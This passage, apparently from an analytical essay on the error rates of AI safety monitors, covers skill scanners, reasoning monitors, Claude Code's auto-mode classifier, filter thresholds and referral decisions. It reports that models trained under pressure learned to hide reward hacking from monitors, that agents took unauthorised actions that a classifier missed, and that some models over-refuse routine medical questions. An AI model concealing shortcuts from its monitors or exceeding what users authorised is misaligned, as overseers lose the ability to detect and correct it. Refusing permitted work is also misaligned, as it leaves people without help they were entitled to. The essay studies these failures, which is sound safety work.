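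They checked their count on a random sample of 100 of the 705, judged 92 to be correct detections, and found no sign of malicious intent in any of the 92. But one person made these judgements by reading the documentation, which a competent attacker would make look innocent. If any skill in the group is malicious, the scanners misjudged it, and nobody has published how many malicious skills those scanners miss.

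An agent's actions can also differ from the instructions in a document. When Taneja and Weber gave an agent 53 cleared skills containing such instructions, it attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them. In a separate test, the agent issued 144 commands while following 39 skills, and only two of those commands appeared word for word in the documentation. Fifty were of a kind that appeared nowhere in the documentation's code. All 50 fell into the product's general category for routine commands, so the mismatch did no obvious damage in this sample. Still, a scan of the documentation had examined something other than what the agent ran.

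This registry also contains unfinished scans. Taneja and Weber left out 1,574 skills that no scanner had objected to but that had not completed all their scans. Including them would have raised the count from 705 to 732, and "nothing objected" would then have covered cases in which, as they put it, "nothing looked". Koc and colleagues group error and missing results with clean ones as "non-positive". That is reasonable for measuring how much the scanners' flags overlap, but anyone who used the category to count safe skills would be counting missing scans as passes. Taneja and Weber's early scripts made a similar error by silently discarding any piece of code on which their classifier failed. The corrected versions report the number of failures.

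### When the signal disappears

A monitor can also check everything for the right problem and still raise no alarm, because the evidence it relies on is no longer there. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This helps catch reward hacking, in which a model in training takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes "I'll just make the test pass", but only while the model keeps writing such things.

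Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

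If a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others, its miss rate is the share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period early in the run, and that the 26% rise in hack-like features means it took 1,260 in a similar period at the end. The number the monitor missed would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it caught would have fallen from 888 to about 801, which would look like a modest improvement. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% fall while shortcuts became more common.

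The pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of the model's shortcuts continued at a roughly constant rate. This is one comparison between small runs, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

Reasoning can also stop revealing misbehaviour when training puts no direct pressure on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models in which the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described actually solving the problem, so a monitor reading that reasoning would find an account of honest work. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general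 argument for expecting such results. Baum argues that training can favour violations the monitor doesn't detect if breaking a rule earns more reward than obeying it, even after an imperfect monitor's penalties.

Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning shows, and for a while nobody measured this. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability, but the test did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

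A more capable monitor would help little once the text it reads no longer mentions the shortcut. Google could tell that fewer mentions did not mean fewer shortcuts because it also measured shortcuts in the solutions themselves. An operator whose flags fall by half needs evidence independent of the monitor, such as a sample of finished work that people check directly, before treating the fall as an improvement.

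## Do people check less after an all-clear?

A wrong "safe" label is most dangerous when the person who receives it stops checking. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes between complying with an alarm system and relying on it. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes because a collision warning beeps. Reliance is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent, as when a driver glances at the radio because nothing has beeped.

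Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the probability that there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is 1 minus the residual risk. False alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value, and misses lower the negative one. In the running example, only 7% of the guard model's flags were correct (540 of 7,470), compared with 99.5% of its "safe" verdicts. A user who kept seeing it flag harmless requests would have good reason to doubt its flags but hardly any reason to doubt its "safe" verdicts.

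### How false alarms affect trust in silence

People don't separate the two this neatly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key whenever its value left a permitted range. One group had no help, and the other three had a voice alarm. Two of the groups with an alarm knew in advance which kind of error it would make. Each student did 80 trials, and the gauge failed in half of them.

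| Alarm | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

Misses reduced only students' reliance on the alarm's silence, as Meyer's analysis predicts. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). When it was silent, they kept watching the gauge and noticed about 95% of the failures it missed, though they did somewhat worse on the joystick task.

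False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to notice a failure themselves. The students with the false-alarm-prone alarm also steered worse during silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they didn't need to watch the gauge until it sounded.

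Some of that watching may have been sensible preparation. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could expect to be judging one within seconds, and an early look at the gauge might have helped them decide faster. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but note that these students took longer to decide. The students may simply have concluded that the device was unreliable, without considering which kind of error it made.

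Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar spillover when neither type of verdict was perfect. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 among nine blurred digits that appeared for two seconds. In some rounds, a red or green light beforehand indicated "threat" or "no threat". In two of the four groups, the green light was right 90% of the time, but the red light was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The researchers measured reliance by comparing how readily students reported a threat after a green light and with no light. Students with the more accurate red light relied on the green light, while those with the less accurate red light showed no reliance on it, even though it was right just as often.

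For the other two groups, the researchers varied the green light's accuracy instead and kept the red light right 90% of the time. Compliance with the red light didn't change significantly, but with about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Students in all four groups would have done better by following the lights without looking at the digits.

Both colours were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the common explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses doesn't fit this experiment well. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, and so stop relying on a system as soon as they doubt any part of it. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports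 the same pattern in response times but not in the confidence students expressed. Asking users how much they trust a "safe" label may therefore not reveal how they treat it.

False alarms don't always reduce reliance, because a more sensitive alarm usually misses less. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Across 80 aircraft, one version of the alert gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and a more sensitive version gave 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the more sensitive version, pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better. The share of silent cases that were misses fell from 29% (10 of 34) to 18% (4 of 22), so pilots had more reason to leave the traffic display unchecked when the alert was silent. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues,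 the extra false alarms didn't come with fewer misses, because the perfect alarm already had none.

These experiments probably overstate how vigilant people would be with an AI filter. Problems came up in about half the cases, so students who stopped looking soon suffered the consequences. The students who caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed also knew that it would miss some, and they could check the gauge themselves. Harm in real traffic is much rarer and misses are seldom discovered, so a user gets little practice at doubting a "safe" verdict.

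### Approving an agent's actions by hand

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In Meyer's terms, the permission prompt is an alarm that sounds for almost every command and is almost always false. One would expect low compliance with such an alarm, and users do approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August it was 97%.

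A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were surely harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do scrutinise some requests. Many users, however, avoid some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

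*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that the problem extends beyond one product. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

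Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, and some quick approvals are reasonable. Still, only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have no systematic way to find a bad approval later.

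Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that diffs help because they give people something concrete to check.

### How auto mode replaces the person

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. A second model, the classifier, "reviews actions instead of you" (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). If the classifier allows an action, Claude Code runs it without asking anyone. Current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

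Many actions don't reach the classifier at all. Anthropic describes three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that can't change anything, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None, though the user can review the edits later through version control |
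| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project folder | The classifier |

When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends rules as broad as the "python" rule that some Codex users had set, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In stage 1, the model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model receives the same material again in stage 2, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Because stage 2 only receives actions that stage 1 flagged, it can remove false alarms and add misses, but it can't add false alarms or catch what stage 1 missed.

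Anthropic's test results follow this pattern:

| Test set | Error | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's instructions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 released about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 had flagged (1 − 0.4/8.5). It also released about 11% of the dangerous real-session actions that stage 1 had flagged ((17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6)).

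If 100,000 actions reached the classifier and 100 of them were dangerous, Stage 1 alone would stop about 93 dangerous actions and 8,490 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore let ten more dangerous actions run but prevent roughly 8,100 needless blocks. The share of blocks that were justified would rise from 1% to 17%, which should make people more likely to take a block seriously. Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

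The 17% miss rate is itself uncertain because it rests on nine misses among 52 actions. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

The interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, which accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic collected the actions. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The true miss rate may therefore be higher, as with verification bias in medicine.

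In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treats this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's recorded history. Anthropic says it has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

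The classifier judges consent from only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its actions, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. But if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

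When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer route, as in Codex. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A long run of approvals never triggers a review, no matter how many of them were wrong.

### The comparison with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default rests largely on a comparison with people. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, and the remaining cells follow by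 subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

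Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. They may have learned from each harmless prompt to treat prompts as false alarms, though tiredness could produce the same decline.

With so many testers, chance is a minor concern (the 95% interval for 13.6% is roughly 12% to 16%). The setting matters more, because the testers were working in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose own company's database was at stake would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

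The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. "Clearly dangerous" commands are the easiest kind for a model with explicit rules against destructive actions. The classifier did worse on the 52 real cases, where the difficulty was judging whether the user had consented. Real users have an advantage there because they know what they meant by their instructions. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study, so the two can't be fully compared.

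Anthropic designed the study and published it in support of a product decision. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to explain by the details of the setting alone, and it fits the developers' own accounts of their habits. The result is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than people who approve actions out of habit. It is much weaker evidence about how the classifier compares with careful review, and in March Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

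Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks.

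### Tests by outside researchers

Two of the outside evaluations that Anthropic cites come from companies it worked with. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

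Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test could show very little about the classifier.

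Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates by testing harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but how much the user has permitted is not. The requests covered routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions that followed (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

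Part of the problem was the tier structure, which lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the command an agent expected to use was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. The user may be able to undo such an edit through version control, but has to notice it first.

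The classifier did no better on the 160 actions that it did review, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives counts that imply 27 blocks among 91 unauthorised actions and 22 among 69 authorised ones. An approval therefore multiplied the odds of harm by 0.703/0.681, or about 1.03, so in these scenarios it was almost no evidence that the user had authorised the action.

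The classifier also responded more to the scale of an action than to whether the user had permitted it. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when the request covered the widest range of objects.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and they say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workloads are so different. They also tested the version available in spring 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. Even so, both sets of results suggest that the classifier has trouble deciding how far a vague instruction extends. An operator whose users write vague instructions should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

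Even when the user's instruction is clear, following it can cause harm that the classifier has no way to detect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool containing harmful code. In one, the user asks the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, and the script behind that command also deletes three tables. Auto mode approved the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. Across 102 such tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

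These figures reflect auto mode's design rather than the product as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers ran Claude Code with another company's model as the agent and a third company's model as the classifier. They were also promoting their own alternative, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the approving model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or undoes the changes. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same models, the share of hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Most of auto mode's misses on these tasks therefore came from a lack of information rather than poor judgement.

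Another outside test examined which actions a defence would allow if an agent proposed them. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and generated actions that the tasks did not need. They weighted each action by its potential harm, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at a file. By this measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded actions, while four other defences allowed 8% to 13%.

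However, auto mode refused far fewer legitimate actions than the other defences. On the legitimate actions where Sharma and colleagues could compare all five defences, it refused at most 2.5%, while the others refused between 5% and 40%. Auto mode's 30% score is based on fewer actions than the other scores because the agent declined to propose some of them, so the exact gap between the scores is uncertain. The pattern matches Anthropic's figures, in which stage 2 has more misses but very few interruptions.

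Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But its own study implies that another permission prompt would do little for people used to clicking "approve". A person asked to approve `make migrate` also sees the same harmless-looking text as the classifier. A list of the tables the command would delete would give the reviewer something to object to, much as a diff does. However, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested such reports only with a model as the approver.

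## Where should the line fall when a miss costs more than a false alarm?

In the earlier example, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier let ten more dangerous actions run and avoided roughly 8,100 needless blocks. That trade is worthwhile if one dangerous action does less harm than about 800 needless blocks. Anyone who draws a line between "safe" and "unsafe" makes a similar trade, even if nobody writes down how much harm each kind of error does.

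### The two-label rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_miss the cost of clearing a harmful item, and C_FA the cost of flagging a harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, clearing the item costs p × C_miss on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. Clearing is cheaper when

p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_FA

Solving for p gives the rule:

clear the item only if p < C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

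Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 10 and a miss as a loss of 1,000. The threshold for blocking a request is then a risk of 10 / 1,010, or 0.99%. In the running example of 100,000 requests, the 92,530 that the guard labels "safe" have a residual risk of 0.5%, so the operator should clear them even though a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. Blocking them all would avoid 460 misses, a loss of 460,000, but it would refuse 92,070 harmless requests, a loss of 920,700.

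The same costs justify blocking every request the guard flags, although only 7.2% of them are harmful. Refusing the 6,930 harmless ones costs 69,300, but letting the 540 harmful ones through would cost 540,000.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Requests labelled "unsafe" (7.2% harmful) | Requests labelled "safe" (0.5% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Clear | Clear |
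| 10 | 9.1% | Clear | Clear |
| 100 | 0.99% | Block | Clear |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | Block | Block |

This guard's verdict affects the decision only if a miss is between about 13 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the operator should ignore the flags, and above it the guard's "safe" label isn't reliable enough to act on.

The 0.5% is an average, but the rule applies to each item. In the earlier example, 7.5% of the 4,000 borderline requests were harmful. Blocking all 4,000 would add 37,000 in false-alarm costs and avoid 300,000 in miss costs. A guard can therefore pass the test on average even though its line is far too lenient.

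### What a 50% threshold assumes

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule gives a threshold of 50%, which means picking the more probable label. *DARWIN* did this with ShieldGemma. An operator who thinks a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm but keeps the 50% threshold would clear items with up to fifty times the acceptable risk.

This reasoning requires the score to be a true probability for the operator's own traffic. LLaDA-Guard's score assumes that 50% of traffic is harmful. If only 1% is, a score of 50% means a true probability of 1%, which is almost exactly the right threshold when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. A 50% threshold on the score works in this case because two errors happen to cancel: it assumes too high a base rate, and it treats misses and false alarms as equally costly. If 20% of traffic is harmful, the errors don't cancel,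 and the operator would have to lower the threshold on the score to about 4%.

Other ways of choosing a threshold also contain an unstated judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guard classifiers, calls a threshold "optimal" if it maximises the Youden index, which adds the share of harmful items caught to the share of harmless items passed. This gives the two error rates equal weight. With a 1% base rate, there are 99 harmless items for every harmful one, so a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate produces 99 times as many errors as a one-point rise in the miss rate. Treating those two rises as equally bad implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 20%, the same method implies that a miss is 4 times as bad.

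The study's alternative is a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful item. This method gives no weight to false alarms, and a single mislabelled example could lower the threshold.

Hu compares whole filters by weighing misses against false alarms, and finds OLMo-2-7B the best choice when harmful content is rare (5% or less), despite its 54% miss rate. The comparison doesn't include running no filter. With a 1% base rate, OLMo beats no filter only if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. At that point Qwen2.5-32B, which misses 8.7% of harmful items and flags 18.6% of harmless ones, is better than either. Qwen's lead there is small enough that sampling error could reverse it, but on these figures, no filter is better than a lenient one when harmful content is rare and misses do little harm.

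### What over-refusal costs

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and how much harm it does depends heavily on what the user gets instead. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put medical and biological questions to Anthropic's model through its API. On three text benchmarks, it refused between 12% and 20% of the questions, while two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. In a fourth benchmark, the task is to name the ten most likely rare diseases from a list of a patient's symptoms. The model refused 1,115 of those 1,122 cases. Severe metabolic disorders of childhood were among the cases it refused most often.

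A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so under the rule its threshold should be lower. But that hardly seems to justify refusing to suggest a diagnosis of phenylketonuria.

Anthropic's documentation describes a fallback in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions that trigger a block. If the fallback worked, a false alarm would do little harm, since Opus 4.8 got 95% of one medical exam right. Anthropic could then reasonably set a very low threshold for blocking. But Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of the fallback in 1,945 refusals. Those users would have received no answer, so false alarms at the same threshold would do much more harm.

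Low thresholds don't necessarily catch more real hazards either. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. One routine task asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One dangerous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones.

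For such a system the multiplier m / (1 − f) is above 1, so a task that gets through is more likely to be dangerous than one that nobody screened. The test's design makes this result more likely, because the routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen" and the dangerous ones are written without them. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Moving the filter's threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, since the information that separates the two groups is in files the filter doesn't seem to use.

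A filter with better knowledge of the subject can reduce both misses and false alarms. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), adding Llama Guard 3 cut the rate of harmful biology answers from Google's Gemini from 50.7% to 7.4%, but the guard also blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins. A guard that the researchers trained on biomedical text blocked 1.0% of those prompts and kept the rate of harmful answers at or below 0.5% across 32 models. The researchers tested their own guard, so independent results may be worse. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, also found that models can refuse more high-risk biology questions without refusing more ordinary ones, but it calls for a better definition of the boundary between the two.

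Filters that read only the user's message also overstate the risk of clearing it. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) points out that the model may refuse a harmful request or answer with a warning, so passing the request does no damage in those cases. Suppose the model behind the guard handles 80% of harmful requests safely. The average cost of a miss then falls from 1,000 to 200, and the threshold rises from 0.99% to 4.8%. An operator can't take the 80% from a general test, though, because wording that fools the guard may also fool the model.

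### Why one threshold can't serve every kind of harm

If a false alarm still does 10 units of harm, a missed insult does 20, and missed help with a biological weapon does 100,000, then the thresholds for blocking are 33% for insults and 0.01% for weapons help. A single threshold of 0.99% would be too low for insults and too high for weapons help. It would block a request with a 5% chance of being an insult, which would do 9.5 units of harm on average, when clearing it would do 1. It would also clear a request with a 0.5% chance of helping to make a weapon, which would do 500 units of harm on average, when blocking it would do about 10.

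If a request might involve several kinds of harm, the operator can add up the expected costs. With p_k as the probability of harm type k, C_k as the cost of missing it, and the types not overlapping, the rule becomes:

clear the item only if Σ p_k C_k < (1 − Σ p_k) × C_FA

Very low thresholds are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the residual risk for weapons is below 0.01%, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cleared requests and find no misses. For harms this severe, an operator can't rely on a filter's score alone. Wintermute and colleagues mention other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

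The same threshold can also produce very different error rates across categories. In part of the legal material in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set for guard models, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 60% of the harmless items in one risk category and none in three others, though each rate is probably based on only a few items. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives firmer evidence using probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in broad data, then tested it on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Across five models, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

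Refitting the thresholds to these matched pairs still left the average of the two error rates between 23% and 33%. Schwarz also trained probes directly on matched pairs for three models, and those probes could tell the paired examples apart. An operator who wants a strict line for biology therefore needs training examples of legitimate biology as well as a lower threshold.

Even if a classifier's probabilities were perfect, people would disagree about how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. The operator loses a customer when it refuses a harmless request, but a stranger may suffer from a miss, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for flagging too high. A strict filter shifts the burden to researchers and patients, who have no say in how strict it is. Wintermute and colleagues call the acceptable level of risk a matter of human values and governance, and argue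 that a public chatbot should not have the same standard as a restricted service for verified scientists.

OpenAI already uses different thresholds for different harms and users. It plans to withhold practical weapons information from under-18s even when there is no sign of violent intent, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It reports any child sexual abuse material it identifies to a US clearing house, whether or not harm is imminent, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, it made just over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. The counts reflect different base rates as well as different thresholds, and one user can generate several child-safety reports.

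### An account below the threshold for police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". CGTN (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that employees had debated a referral. Police allege that about eight months after the account was flagged, the 18-year-old suspect linked to it killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

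The account crossed OpenAI's line for a ban but not its line for a referral to the police. The company had labeled it serious, but the police received nothing and had no reason to take precautions, so for them the decision worked like an all-clear.

The two-label rule would set the threshold for referral by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Requiring the attack to be imminent can exclude a person who is fairly likely to attack but not soon. One argument for the requirement is that police can do more about a plan for tomorrow than about a troubling conversation. In the formula, the harm from a miss means only the harm that a referral would have prevented, and nobody knows whether police would have prevented this attack.

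One terrible outcome can't establish that the line was in the wrong place, because any threshold short of referring everyone will miss somebody. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts looked as worrying as this one. Suppose there were 1,000 and a single owner went on to kill. Referring them all would be right if a preventable attack is at least 999 times as bad as a needless police inquiry. Many people would accept 999 needless inquiries to prevent eight deaths. If there were 100,000 such accounts, the attack would have to be about 100,000 times as bad, and the answer would be much less obvious.

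O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account if it discovered it now. That is weak evidence of how the new criteria treat other accounts, because OpenAI already knew the outcome in this case. O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", and Global News asked when the changes took effect but got no answer. If they took effect before the attack, then by OpenAI's own reasoning, a second look at the accounts it had already banned should have led to a referral.

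A new threshold doesn't affect old decisions unless someone reopens them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. The cases to sample would include those that reviewers had "dismissed or deprioritized as low risk", a category in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The 200 referrals, like other enforcement totals, can't replace such a review, and Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for them.

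Canadians disagree about what should change. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about how companies decide rather than more reports to police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, stresses that no rule specifies what an AI company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. For now, the company decides how to weigh misses against false alarms. Lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the company counted damage to its own reputation among the harms of a false alarm.

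## When should a monitor decline to judge?

A monitor with only two labels has to clear or block every item, including those it can barely judge. Abstention lets it decline to judge an item and pass it to a person or another system instead. Each referral takes time, so the operator has to decide which items are worth referring.

### Chow's rule with three actions

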